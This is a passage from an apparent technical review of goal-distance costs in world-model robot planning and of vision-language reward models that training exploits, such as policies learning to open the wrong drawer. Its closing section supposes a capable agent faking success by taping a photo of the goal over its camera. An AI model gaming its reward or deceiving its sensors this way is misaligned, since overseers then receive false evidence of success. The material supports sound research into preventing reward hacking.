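Sakib and colleagues measured how much weight a goal distance actually gives to the robot's hand and to the object in Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. They moved each separately and recorded the effect on the goal distance of JEPA-WM, a published planner that compares DINOv2 features. In all nine object tasks, moving only the hand by 5 centimetres increased this distance 2.6 to 14 times as much as leaving only the object off target by the margin that separates success from failure. The arm covered about half of the image and accounted for 72 to 79 percent of the squared distance.

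They then ran the planner on six of these tasks, with 12 attempts at each, and let it test every candidate plan in an exact copy of the simulator so that its predictions were always right. It solved 0 of 72. In a second run they changed only the target, from the final image to a frame 20 steps ahead in a demonstration of the same episode, and the planner solved 65 of 72.

The cost function still gave more weight to the arm in the second run. But if the demonstration shows a hand closed round a drawer handle and then the same hand a little further back, matching the arm's pose also opens the drawer. The experiment shows that the plain distance can handle objects when the target is close by and lies on a route where arm and object moved together. It isn't a working method, because a robot that already has a demonstration of the exact task has little need to plan.

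### The information is usually there

In TwoRoom, the encoder kept the positions that matter, so the fault there is not missing position information. Singh fitted a linear formula to read the dot's position from the embedding, and its error averaged 1.7 units on new images. You et al. found that methods that use only each embedding's nearest neighbours could reconstruct the floor plan of both rooms, while methods that preserve long distances folded it onto itself. In Meta-World, a linear readout of the features located the object to within the success margin, even though the overall distance between those features barely changed with the object's position.

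A distance can barely reflect such information because it weights all the numbers in the embedding equally. If two of 192 numbers tracked the dot's position and the other 190 varied for other reasons, those 190 would dominate the distance. A linear readout can give those 190 a weight of zero.

The information in the embedding is not always precise enough. Hara and Suzuki (2026), in *Supervise What Decides Success*, tested four world models on stacking cubes, which counts as solved only if the hand ends within 2 centimetres of its goal position. The hand positions read from the embeddings were typically off by 2.1 to 4.0 centimetres, so none of the models could reliably distinguish a success from a near miss. They then trained LeWorldModel to make the relevant positions readable from its embeddings. Training on the hand alone cut the error to 0.14 centimetres but did not raise the success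 rate. Training on both hand and object raised it by 5 percentage points, from a base of 30 percent. The gains on Cube and Push-T were about 3.5 points each. A more precise embedding therefore helps somewhat, but the planner still uses the same distance to compare embeddings.

### Errors of the distance and errors of the predictor

When a plan fails, the predictor may have been wrong about where it would lead, or the distance may have ranked a worse outcome as closer to the goal. An engineer with a simulator can find out which by running both the robot's chosen plan and a better one, encoding the images that actually result, and comparing their distances to the goal. If the chosen plan's image is still closer to the goal, the distance is at fault; otherwise, the predictor is.

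Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *PhyLatent*, found both distance errors and prediction errors in LeWorldModel's failures at moving a cube. In one case, the chosen plan left the cube 10 centimetres from its goal, while an alternative would have left it 1.5 centimetres away. The encoded real outcomes scored 207 and 345 respectively (lower is better), so the planner would have chosen the worse plan even with perfect prediction. In another case, the real outcomes were ranked correctly, with 227 for the failed plan and 81 for the good one, but the predicted outcomes scored 3 and 55, so the planner chose the failed plan.

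They also found cases of the lamp problem described in earlier sections. In about 20 percent of their tests on the cube task, changing only the appearance made the distance misorder states it had previously ordered correctly. One failed attempt succeeded when they restored the original appearance for just the first round of planning.

These are single cases, but You et al. ran the comparison on a larger scale. They replaced the predictor with an oracle, a copy of the simulator that carried out each candidate plan and returned the true final image. With the plain distance, success on the most distant goals rose from 31 to 38 percent on Cube but fell from 14 to 13 percent on Push-T and from 24 to 19 percent on TwoRoom, which suggests that bad predictions were not the main problem.

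Exact predictions can make planning worse when the distance score is misleading. In TwoRoom, the dot often stopped beside the doorway, where a step towards the goal raises the score before later steps lower it. You et al. suspect that the learned predictor sometimes underestimated this rise and so carried the dot past the obstacle by luck. The oracle tests used 100 start and goal pairs per setting and a single random seed, so a gap of a few points means little. The overall results agree with Singh's measurements. In his reproduction, the planner looked only 25 steps ahead, but the predictor was still informative at 75 steps, with less than a fifth of the error of assuming that nothing moves.

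### Shortest paths between recorded images

If the distance is reliable over short stretches, a planner can add up many short stretches instead of measuring one long one. This is the idea of the Neighborhood Graph Cost, which You and colleagues built on top of an unchanged LeWorldModel. They encode 5,000 images from the training recordings and link two of them if each is among the other's 15 nearest neighbours. Each link is as long as the distance between its two embeddings. For a predicted outcome q and a goal g that are not already neighbours, the cost is

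C(q, g) = min over i, j of (‖q − vᵢ‖ + Dᵢⱼ + ‖vⱼ − g‖).

Here vᵢ is one of the four recorded images nearest to q, vⱼ is one of the four nearest to g, and Dᵢⱼ is the length of the shortest path between vᵢ and vⱼ along the links. Suppose one plan ends against the wall, at a direct distance of 4 from the goal, and another ends in the doorway, at a direct distance of 6. Along the links, the wall is 11 from the goal and the doorway is 7. Ranking the plans by distance along the links instead of direct distance therefore changes the choice from the wall to the doorway.

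The table shows success for the most distant goals tested. The middle column is a control that uses the same recorded images but measures straight-line distances between them.

| Task | Plain distance | Recorded images, straight lines | Neighborhood Graph Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom, 75 steps | 27% | 41% | 95% |
| Reacher, 100 steps | 81% | 82% | 100% |
| Cube, 100 steps | 35% | 33% | 51% |
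| Push-T, 100 steps | 13% | 10% | 28% |

The control rules out the explanation that the graph helps merely by keeping plans close to familiar images. A search with the graph takes at most 7 percent longer. Searching four times as many candidate plans with the plain distance raised its success by no more than 3.2 points.

With the oracle in place of the predictor, the graph cost solved all the TwoRoom tasks and raised success on the most distant Cube goals from 50 to 74 percent. So the predictor's errors matter more once the distance improves. But success on distant Push-T goals was only 36 percent even with exact predictions. A gripper a few millimetres from a cube looks almost the same as one holding it, so the graph is likely to link the two states, although the gripper can lift the cube in only one of them. The links also run both ways, so the graph, like every symmetric distance, treats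 mending a broken cup as no harder than breaking it.

The method depends on having no false links. With half as many recorded images, the TwoRoom graph had one link through the wall, and success was 22 points lower. Other things changed too, so the link may not explain the whole drop. In a separate run with two links through the wall, the planner solved 16 percent of the tasks whose shortest path used them and 96 percent of the others.

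### Nearby targets on recorded routes

Graph Anchors, by Sakib and colleagues, keeps the plain distance and moves the target closer. It also builds a graph from recorded images, with one-way links between consecutive frames of a recording and two-way links between similar frames of different recordings. Before each round of planning, it finds the shortest route through the graph from the current image to the goal image. Its temporary target, called the anchor, is the frame a few moves along that route. It scores a plan by how close it gets to the anchor at any point rather than where it ends, so the robot can pass through without stopping. For the kitchen robot, an anchor might be a recorded image of the gripper closing on a mug.

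For tasks with objects, the route should follow real recordings as far as possible. In the routes that Sakib and colleagues examined, a jump between two similar frames moved the T-shaped block by 22 pixels on average, with no recorded push to cause the movement. They therefore give each jump a weight of 3 and each recorded move a weight of 1, and the planner picks the route with the lowest total. A route of six recorded moves totals 6, while a route of two recorded moves and two jumps totals 8, so the planner takes the recorded route. If jumps and moves had the same weight of 1, the route with jumps would total only 4 and the planner would take it instead.

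Sakib and colleagues compared two settings of the method with the plain distance and their own version of the Neighborhood Graph Cost. The navigation setting places anchors six moves ahead, while the contact setting places them two moves ahead and adds a penalty for jumps.

| Planner | Medium maze, 200 steps | Large maze, 400 steps | TwoRoom, 75 steps | Push-T, 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain distance | 13% | 10% | 31% | 5% |
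| Neighborhood Graph Cost | 100% | 24% | 99% | 11% |
| Graph Anchors, navigation | 85% | 76% | 93% | 30% |
| Graph Anchors, contact | 94% | 13% | 100% | 71% |

In the medium maze, the share of decisions that brought the robot closer rose from 48 to 72 percent, slightly more than the 71 percent that the calculation above requires. The increase on Push-T from 30 to 71 percent supports the diagnosis, because the two settings use the same distance and differ mainly in how closely they follow recorded pushes.

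No single setting works for every task, so somebody has to choose one for each. The contact setting almost always fails in the large maze. The method also needs recordings that cover the route, but they don't have to show skilled behavior. In the medium maze, a graph built from random movement reached 90 percent success. For Cube, the best success rate was 39 percent, up from 19. In 15 of 40 failures with the navigation setting, the arm never touched the cube, and a good target can't make up for a missed grasp. The anchors also need a predictor that works at short range. They raised DINO-WM's success in TwoRoom from 70 to 95 percent, but in the medium maze it reached only 20 percent because it could not reliably get to targets six moves away.

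### Learned goal costs

A third repair trains a new scoring function on top of the frozen features. Singh's version is a small network that takes two embeddings and estimates the number of steps between them. It learns from pairs of frames in the same recording, so it needs no manual labels. He compared it with the distance between positions read from the embeddings, for goals 100 steps away in TwoRoom.

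| Goal cost | Reproduced model | Original LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|
| Plain distance | 26% | 14% |
| Distance between positions | 88% | 70% |
| Estimated number of steps | 98% | 34% |

In the reproduced model, the step estimate tracked straight-line distance less accurately than the position readout did, but it led to better plans. For two points equally far apart, the step estimate was 24 percent higher if the wall lay between them, whereas the plain distance measure was 4 percent lower.

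The order reverses for the original model, whose predictor is less accurate. The network had learned from embeddings of real images, but during planning it scores predicted embeddings, and its error on those was 74 percent higher. Training it on both kinds cut the gap to 11 percent. The table shows this version, which still performed worse than the simple readout. A flexible network can make large errors on inputs unlike its training data, while a linear formula's errors tend to grow more gradually. These results come from one simulated environment, with one training run per model.

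Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, let the planner gather its own training data. It starts close to the goal, where the plain distance works, and records its attempts. A small network then adjusts the embeddings so that later moments on a successful route score as closer than earlier ones, with the loss

max(0, m + c(later) − c(earlier)).

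With a margin m of 1, a later moment that scores 5 and an earlier one that scores 4 give a loss of 2, which falls to zero once the later moment scores at least 1 below the earlier one. The planner then starts from farther away, using the improved score, and the cycle repeats. The success rate rose from 54 to 98 percent in a world with two rooms and from 82 to 96 percent in a U-shaped maze, on 50 test cases each. The improved score also ordered positions better in new layouts with the wall and door moved. The method needed 6,121 practice runs for the two-room world, a signal of success, and a way to start the agent at chosen distances from the goal. A simulator provides all of these, which would be hard to get in a real kitchen.

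Learned costs have had less success with objects. In the Meta-World tests, a cost trained to estimate the time remaining solved none of the six object tasks, because moving the arm takes up most of that time. A cost that first rewarded reaching the object and then moving it had a 68 percent success rate with exact predictions. With the learned predictor, the rate fell almost to zero because the predicted embeddings blurred the details of contact.

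Other groups retrain the world model itself. PhyLatent uses true positions from a simulator during training. Together with several other changes, this raised average success over four tasks from 80 to 87 percent. *LiND-JEPA* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes part of the embedding change by a linear rule for each action. On average, it reached 92 percent of nearby goals and 70 percent of distant ones, and LeWorldModel's average for distant goals was 27 points lower. LiND-JEPA still scores plans by the plain distance to the goal image, which suggests that the way a model learns to predict can make that distance more useful.

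## What optimization does to an imperfect judge of success

Suppose the kitchen robot's measure of success almost always scores successes above failures across thousands of recorded attempts. Training the robot to raise that score can still make it do the wrong thing more often. Most of the recorded failures look nothing like success, so they are easy to tell from successes. But some failures score very well, and training makes a behaviour more frequent whenever it scores better than what the robot would otherwise have done.

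### How training reweights outcomes

Many training methods start from a policy that already succeeds some of the time and penalize it for moving away from that starting point. The trained policy π should maximize

E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where r is the score of a whole attempt, π₀ is the initial policy, KL measures how far the two policies' behaviour differs, and β sets the size of the penalty. A small β means hard optimization. The solution has a simple form, which Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, used to work out what a flawed score does to a robot. (This is a different group from the one behind SERL.) The probability of each possible attempt τ becomes

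π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ) / β).

Training multiplies the frequency of each kind of attempt by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose the kitchen robot has to put a mug on the shelf, and the mug stands next to a bowl. At first it shelves the mug in 20 percent of attempts, the bowl instead in 15 percent, and neither in 65 percent. The judge of success scores these outcomes 0.8, 0.75 and 0.2. With β at 0.5, the multipliers are 4.95, 4.48 and 1.49, and after rescaling the shares are about 38, 26 and 37 percent. The robot now shelves the mug nearly twice as often, but it also shelves the bowl nearly twice as often.

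Under light optimization, an outcome becomes more frequent exactly when its average score exceeds the average over all attempts, which is about 0.40 here. The bowl becomes more frequent even though it scores slightly less than the mug, because most of the attempts it replaces score 0.2.

Harder optimization makes the order of the top two scores matter. In the table, judge A gives the scores above, and judge B swaps the top two, giving the bowl 0.8 and the mug 0.75.

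| β | Judge A: mug | Judge A: bowl | Judge B: mug | Judge B: bowl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 20% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 26% | 34% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 68% | 31% | 44% | 55% |
| 0.05 | 78% | 22% | 33% | 67% |
| 0.02 | 94% | 6% | 10% | 90% |

With judge A, the bowl's share rises and then falls as successes replace it. With judge B, success more than doubles before it collapses. At β = 0.5 the two judges give nearly the same results, so an engineer who watched only the success rate would be satisfied with both. The table assumes that all attempts of the same kind get the same score. Real scores vary, and hard optimization then favours whichever outcome accounts for most of the very highest scores.

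### Opening the wrong drawer

Luo and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with vision-language reward models. These large networks, pretrained on images and text, score an attempt using camera images of it and a written instruction. They need no examples of the particular task, which makes them attractive as general-purpose judges. The main model tested was Robometer, which estimates the probability of success from eight images.

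A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The upper drawer was already partly open. If the robot failed at the task and pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further, the researchers counted the attempt as a wrong-object failure. They took these measurements from the simulator, which the reward models had no access to. The initial policy, learned from demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2 percent of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 percent. The table shows the changes after training, in percentage points.

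| Score used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer, with its makers' own training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True task completion, from the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Both outcomes rose in all five Robometer runs. With three more runs for each reward, the policies trained on Robometer ended with a wrong-object failure rate 8.3 points higher than those trained on true completion. Both groups started from the same policy and used the same training algorithm, so the difference comes from the reward.

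The makers' recipe ends an attempt once Robometer's probability of success passes 0.6. In a related set of drawer attempts, this test accepted 73 percent of the successes and 89 percent of the wrong-object failures.

A second initial policy, with a different training history and cabinet layout, gave a smaller effect in the same direction. Luo and colleagues compared individual attempts before and after training. Of the attempts that had achieved nothing before training, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Under the reweighting rule, we would expect low-scoring attempts to turn into both of these high-scoring kinds.

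The researchers then ran the trained policies on a real robot arm in front of a matching cabinet, without further training. In 120 trials per condition, the initial policy opened the wrong drawer 8.3 percent of the time, the Robometer policies 24.2 percent and the true-completion policies 10.0 percent. The 14.2-point gap between the two rewards has a clear direction, but its 95 percent interval of about 4 to 25 points leaves its size uncertain. Success rose from 10.8 percent to 17.5 percent with Robometer and 20.0 percent with true completion.

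### Why an accurate score hid the problem

A standard test of a reward model is how often a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, where guessing gives 0.5. On the initial policy's attempts, Robometer reached 0.850. But it reached 0.914 against failures that achieved nothing and only 0.539 against wrong-object failures. Of the 424 failures, 72 were of the second kind, or 17 percent, and the overall figure is the weighted average:

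0.17 · 0.539 + 0.83 · 0.914 ≈ 0.850.

A low figure for a minority of failures barely changes the total. The average scores show the same pattern. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-object failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32, so attempts on the wrong drawer scored far above the overall average.

Robometer's scores depend on the kind of task the instruction describes but depend little on which drawer it names. With the instruction "pick up the cup", the scores of all the drawer-opening attempts fell almost to zero. With "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those that opened the top drawer averaged 0.60. RoboReward-8B also scored the wrong drawer higher, by a smaller margin, although its training data included successful recordings paired with instructions they did not fulfil.

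### Low error and high regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025). They showed that a low training error does not guarantee low regret, which is again the shortfall from the best possible score, here measured by the true reward.

The basic reason is that a training error is an average over recorded attempts. An outcome that is rare in the recordings adds little to the average, however badly the model misjudges it, and optimization can make that outcome common. Suppose successes make up 20 percent of the recordings and score 0.95, ordinary failures score 0, and in one attempt out of 1,000 the robot holds the mug up to the lens and scores 1. If the true score is 1 for a success and 0 for anything else, the average error is

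0.2 · 0.05 + 0.001 · 1 = 0.011.

When β is 0.1, the reweighting rule produces success in 99 percent of attempts and the trick in less than 1 percent. The trick's share rises to 43 percent when β is 0.01 and to 99 percent when β is 0.005. At 0.005, the regret is close to its maximum, although the error on the original recordings is still 0.011. A strong penalty protects the policy in this example only because successes were common enough at the start to outweigh the trick.

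The wrong drawer is a different case because the initial policy often opened it. A light penalty was enough to make that failure more common, and collecting more recordings from the same policy would not have changed the overall accuracy figure.

A reward model's accuracy on held-out recordings still helps predict how well it will train a policy. In *RoboReward*, researchers trained policies for three simulated tasks with reward models taken from various stages of training, and more accurate models led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. Most of these models were successive versions of one network, whose different kinds of error may have shrunk together, so the correlation doesn't help much in choosing between two finished models that make different mistakes. In five of the CriticHack training runs, the growth of wrong-object failures correlated at 0.80 with the overall score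 gap between those failures and the average attempt, but only at 0.10 with accuracy in telling them from successes.

### A prediction made before training

The reweighting rule needs only the initial policy's attempts and their scores, so researchers can use it before they train anything. Luo and colleagues did this with a second simulated task, in which a robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block while another cube, the decoy, stood nearby. The initial policy chose a cube mostly by its position, so a robot that gave up stacking the decoy would usually stack the target instead. Because the two outcomes competed directly, the relevant comparison is whether stacking the decoy scores higher than stacking the target, not whether it scores higher than the average over all attempts.

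Robometer gave higher scores when the stacked cube came from the second of the two positions. When the decoy was nearly the same red as the right cube, position affected the score more than whether the cube was the right one. The researchers predicted that wrong stacks would become more common only if the decoy stood in the second position.

| Arrangement | Prediction | Wrong stacks before | Wrong stacks after |
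|---|---|---|---|
| Target first, near-red decoy second | More | 20% | 69% |
| Target second, near-red decoy first | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| Target first, training with near-red and blue decoys | No increase | 18% | 0% |

The third arrangement is less obvious. Robometer distinguished a blue cube from the red target fairly well, but the policy chose the same position for both decoys, so the blue one led the policy towards the target's position. In the last two arrangements, success rose to 88 and 84 percent. The same reward model therefore produced a good or bad policy depending on where two cubes stood.

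Luo and colleagues turned the rule into a check. An engineer runs the initial policy a few hundred times, labels each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and compares the average scores. If the wrong-object failures score above the attempts they compete with, training will probably make them more common. The check was correct in all nine main studies, and the researchers made seven of those predictions before training. It took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. On videos of the real robot, Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average of 0.59 and all attempts an average of 0.10, so the check would also have flagged those failures.

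The rule predicts the direction of a change more reliably than its size. For the main drawer study, it estimated increases of 9.7 points for success and 7.2 for wrong-object failures, while the measured increases averaged 10.0 and 10.2 over eight runs. Those estimates also used the rise in score that training had produced, which isn't known in advance. The rule only reweights what the initial policy already does, so it can't account for new behaviour that training can produce. The check has a related weakness, because it can only cover failures that someone has thought to label.

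### When similarity to the goal is the score

LIV, one of the reward models in CriticHack, resembles the goal distances described earlier. It encodes the final camera image and the written instruction in the same learned feature space and measures how similar their embeddings are. The instruction takes the place of a photograph of the goal.

The LIV experiments used a form of training that takes less compute. The robot used a diffusion policy, which starts from random noise and refines it into a movement. The researchers left that policy unchanged and trained only a small selector that picked one of 24 fixed noise sequences. The table combines four training runs on the stacking task with a blue decoy, each tested on 64 attempts.

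| Policy | Average similarity to the instruction | Right cube stacked | Wrong cube stacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | −0.170 | 32% | 28% |
| Trained on LIV | −0.163 | 6% | 69% |
| Trained on true success | −0.177 | 88% | 7% |

The policy that did the task best was scored as least similar to the instruction. The differences in similarity are less than 0.015, which might look like noise in individual scores, but a consistent difference is enough to steer training. With a near-red decoy, the same LIV policies showed no clear increase in wrong stacks. On the drawer task, where the similarity score was mostly uninformative, none of six LIV runs increased wrong-object failures, and success changed little.

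Robometer also produced a collapse with this selector in two drawer runs that used one of the training algorithms. Success fell from 17 to 6 percent and wrong-object failures rose from 17 to 84 percent, while the average score more than doubled, as in the late stage of judge B in the earlier table. Across all tasks, reward models and training algorithms, wrong-object failures increased significantly in 11 of the 29 settings.

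### Repairs that change the score

More cautious training did not solve the drawer problem. Wrong-object failures grew at every stage as the policy moved away from its starting point, and stopping early reduced successes as well as these failures. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer" also failed. It ranked wrong-object failures above successes, because Robometer gave the successes high scores under either instruction.

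The repair that worked removes the wrong drawer's movement from the images that are scored. After each simulated attempt, the program returns to the eight moments that Robometer scores, puts every object that the instruction does not name back in its original position, and redraws the images. The unchanged reward model then scores the new images. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, which was the wrong one, the new images show it in its original position, and nothing appears to have happened. On the initial policy's attempts, this cut the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. Successes still averaged 0.61.

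Training on the re-rendered images raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, about the same as training on true completion. In the stacking arrangement with the 69 percent rate of wrong stacks, that rate fell to zero and success rose from 19 to 82 percent. On the real robot, the new policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 percent of trials. When the researchers re-rendered the images without moving anything back, failures increased as before, so the improvement came from the reset.

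A simpler rule gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than a millimetre. It ruined the drawer task, because 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes had moved another drawer that far.

Re-rendering needs a simulator and a list of the objects named in the instruction. It also hides side effects: if the robot knocks over a vase, the vase still appears upright in the scored images. This did no visible harm in the drawer runs, where the policies moved the upper drawer about as often as those trained on true completion. But anyone who cares about the vase would need a separate check for it.

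Luo and colleagues also tried a small success classifier for the drawer task, trained on 384 simulator-labeled attempts, some of them from policies that had already exploited a learned reward. Starting from the second initial policy, the classifier raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. Multiplying its output by Robometer's score gave no measurable further improvement. For this one task, a few hundred labeled attempts of the right kind were more useful than a general model trained on far more data.

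### Exploited rewards and uninformative ones

A judge that rarely gives false credit may also give too little credit for a robot to learn from. Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, separated the problems of false credit and too little credit. SOLE-R1 is a vision-language reward model that describes in words what has changed since the previous moment, then estimates progress towards a written goal. The researchers used it as the only reward for robots that began with random movements and had no demonstrations or signal of true success. The robots reached a success rate of at least 50 percent on 24 of 40 tasks, compared with 7 when GPT-5 was the reward model.

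For each failed task, the reward model's progress scores were compared with the robot's actual progress. If the scores were high but the robot achieved little, it had exploited the reward. If both were low, the reward was uninformative: the model correctly scored the task as unfinished, but its scores did not show the robot which attempts were coming closer. GPT-5 and the Gemini models failed mainly in the first way, and SOLE-R1 mainly in the second.

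The group also reviewed 100 attempts by hand and recorded the main error behind each failure.

| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a success that the images contradict | 9% | 42% | 38% |
| Misses a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Cannot settle an object's state from a partial view | 29% | 11% | 13% |
| Credits an arrangement that only looks right | 15% | 18% | 20% |
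| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% |

The contrast in the first two rows is large, although a hundred attempts spread over several models is a small sample, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro date from 2025. When the gripper hides a mug from the camera, a model that counts the mug as grasped trains the robot to hide mugs, while a model that gives no reward until the mug is visible may never reward a real grasp.

Changes to SOLE-R1's training affected the kind of failure that resulted. Its training data included simulated attempts in which the researchers had inserted random actions, so that the robot made real mistakes. When Schroeder and colleagues replaced these with expert recordings, some partly reversed, exploitation increased substantially. The robots found positions near the goal, such as hovering beside a handle, that the model had not learned to distinguish from progress. When the researchers instead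 removed the written reasoning, the scores became flatter and noisier, and more failures came from a lack of guidance.

### Accepting missed successes to avoid false ones

As with the success classifiers, counting failures as successes usually does more harm than missing real successes. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) began with a vision-language model that answered whether a simulated robot had completed its task. On a nut-fitting task, the model's answers became increasingly favourable during training, although the robot never succeeded.

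Their remedy, Demo2Reward, leaves the model alone and rewrites its instruction. A person supplies a few demonstrations and marks where each one reaches success. The program cuts every demonstration into clips that all start at the beginning and end at different moments, which produces many examples of an unfinished job. A second vision-language model looks at the mistakes and proposes a new wording. The program keeps the wording if it improves

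(share of failures rejected) + 0.01 · (share of successes accepted).

In a task of moving a can, the new wording cut false positives from 26.1 percent to zero, but it also cut the share of successes accepted from 100 to 68.8 percent. The formula gives the original wording a score of 0.749 and the new one 1.007. A wording that always led to the answer "no" would score 1.000, and the search sometimes got stuck on such a wording, so Gumbsch and colleagues ran it ten times and kept the best result.

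The reweighting rule shows why a judge that misses nearly a third of all successes can still train the better policy. This example assumes that the same error rates apply to complete attempts, that a "yes" earns 1 and a "no" earns 0, and that β is 0.2, so a "yes" multiplies an attempt's frequency by e⁵, or about 148. With the original wording, the average multiplier is 148 for successes and 0.739 + 0.261 · 148 ≈ 39 for failures. The ratio is about 3.8, and even unlimited optimization would barely raise it. With the new wording, the multipliers are about 102 and 1. A policy that starts with 20 percent success therefore ends at about 48 percent with the original wording and 96 percent with the new one.

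The measured gains were smaller but in the same direction. In simulation, the new wordings raised success rates by up to 40 percent. A real robot trained with the new wordings to put a lid on a pot did about as well as one trained with a hand-written success test, and about 20 percent better than one trained with the original wording.

Some of the wordings were odd, such as one that called a blue stick red, apparently because the model perceived it that way. The method's examples of failure all show successful attempts before they were complete. None shows the robot putting the lid on the wrong pot, so a wording with no false positives in this test could still reward that mistake.

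### Good enough to select, too weak to train against

In November 2026, Liang, Lin and colleagues published *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a benchmark that compared 27 such judges on the same 1,117 videos of real robots doing 52 tasks. They labeled which parts of each task were complete at every moment, and withdrew credit when the robot undid something it had achieved.

The best judges were useful for comparing finished attempts. Three of them, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, gave the highest final score to the most complete attempt in at least three quarters of the tasks, while a random choice would have picked it in fewer than half. Full successes were about twice as common as usual among the 10% of attempts that Robometer, RoboReward or GPT-6.1 Sol rated highest.

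None of the judges reliably detected when the true state of the task got worse. The best F1 score for detecting these declines was 0.37. RoboReward, one of the best at identifying finished attempts, detected only 4 percent of them. General-purpose models often detected when a robot dropped something, but when it put an object in the wrong place, they reported a decline barely more often than at any other moment. Specialized models did somewhat better with misplaced objects but still missed at least half of these cases. As in the drawer problem, a careful placement in the wrong location looks like progress unless the judge checks it against the instruction.

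A common test misses this weakness because it checks whether scores rise over time in recordings of successful attempts. A judge that ignored the video and scored by elapsed time alone would get a perfect result. When elapsed time and the state of the task diverged, most of the judges' scores followed elapsed time more closely. No judge could indicate that the view needed to assess the task was missing, and many gave scores that indicated progress for images that showed nothing of the task.

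Liang and colleagues conclude that the accuracy a judge needs depends on how hard the system optimizes against it. A roughly correct ranking is enough to pick the best of five finished attempts, and the choice is limited to those five. A robot that practises against the score for thousands of attempts will find the score's errors.

However, even a single round of filtering can pass on a bias. Suppose the robot with the mug and the bowl learns only from attempts that pass a test, and the test accepts 73 percent of successes, 89 percent of wrong-object failures and 2 percent of the rest, the rates measured for Robometer's recipe. Successes would rise from 20 percent of all attempts to about half of the accepted ones, and attempts with the bowl would rise from 15 percent to nearly half.

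Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, used such a filter with more safeguards. Their robot practised inside a world model, and a vision-language judge selected the imagined attempts it would learn from. They first trained the judge on real attempts labeled by people, and accepted an imagined attempt only if the judge's probability of a "yes" exceeded a threshold they could raise. Learning from the imagined attempts raised the success rate on real tasks by 11.6 points. But the filter also depends on the images it receives. When the world model had been trained only on expert recordings, it showed 11 of 20 failed interactions as successes, and even a perfect judge of images would have accepted them. The number fell to one after they added the robot's own attempts to the world model's training data.

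## Whether such goals would be safe in far more capable agents

A robot with few abilities does little harm when it opens the wrong drawer. An agent that could invent technology, persuade people and rebuild its own sensors would have many more ways to reach a high score. The evidence on whether a goal made from example states would be safe in such an agent still consists mostly of arguments, with some small worked examples and a few tests of current systems.

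### A score with a ceiling

An agent that has to maximize the number of mugs on shelves never finishes, since it can always make another mug and another shelf. A score based on distance to a goal has a maximum, which the state in the approved photograph already reaches, so no other state, however strange, can score higher. This is the main reason to hope that such goals stay safe as agents improve. A person has seen and approved at least one of the best-scoring states, whereas the best state under an open-ended score is probably one nobody has seen.

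A dispute about faces shows why the location of the maximum matters. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists gaps in the argument that superhuman AI would probably end in disaster. One is that neural networks generate convincing human faces without leaving out anything important, even though faces are too complicated to define by hand, so networks might learn human values just as well. Nate Soares replied on Twitter: "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He granted that an AI can learn what a face is, but objected that asking it for the most face-like image possible produces something that doesn't look human.

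The two sides had different operations in mind. One defender of Grace's point was thinking of a generator, which produces typical faces, and noted that setting its random inputs to zero, their most probable value, gives an ordinary face. The critics were thinking of a search for the image that a detector scores highest, which they expected to end in something like the hallucinatory pictures of Google's DeepDream. An agent that looks for the best-scoring plan is doing this kind of search.

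Others doubted that a capable agent has to seek whatever most strongly triggers its learned concept of the goal. People don't look for friends that way. An agent could also combine a generator with a detector, as some image programs do, to stay close to things that normally occur, but it would then struggle with requests for anything unusual.

Using distance to a goal is another way to answer Soares. If images are scored by how close they are to a photograph of a real face, the photograph itself gets the best score, and it looks human. But other images may score just as well.

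### Ties at the top

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. If the encoder reduces them to 192, matching the target's embedding imposes 192 conditions and typically leaves 150,336 directions in which the image can still vary. Hardly any of the images that match would occur in an ordinary kitchen, but a capable agent could produce one by putting things in front of the camera that would never get there by themselves.

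A faked result can score higher than the real one under an open-ended score, but under goal distance it can only tie. The agent will still choose the fake if it is more likely to succeed. Suppose success leaves the agent at a distance of 0 and failure leaves it at 10. Putting the mugs on the shelf fails 2 percent of the time, so its expected distance is 0.2. Taping a printed photograph of the mugs on the shelf over the camera lens fails 0.1 percent of the time, so its expected distance is 0.01, and the agent chooses that plan.

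More cameras and more varied examples reduce the number of possible fakes. The earlier proposal for environmental goals would rule out this particular fake, provided the world model can distinguish a shelf of mugs from a picture of one.

### Certainty is never complete

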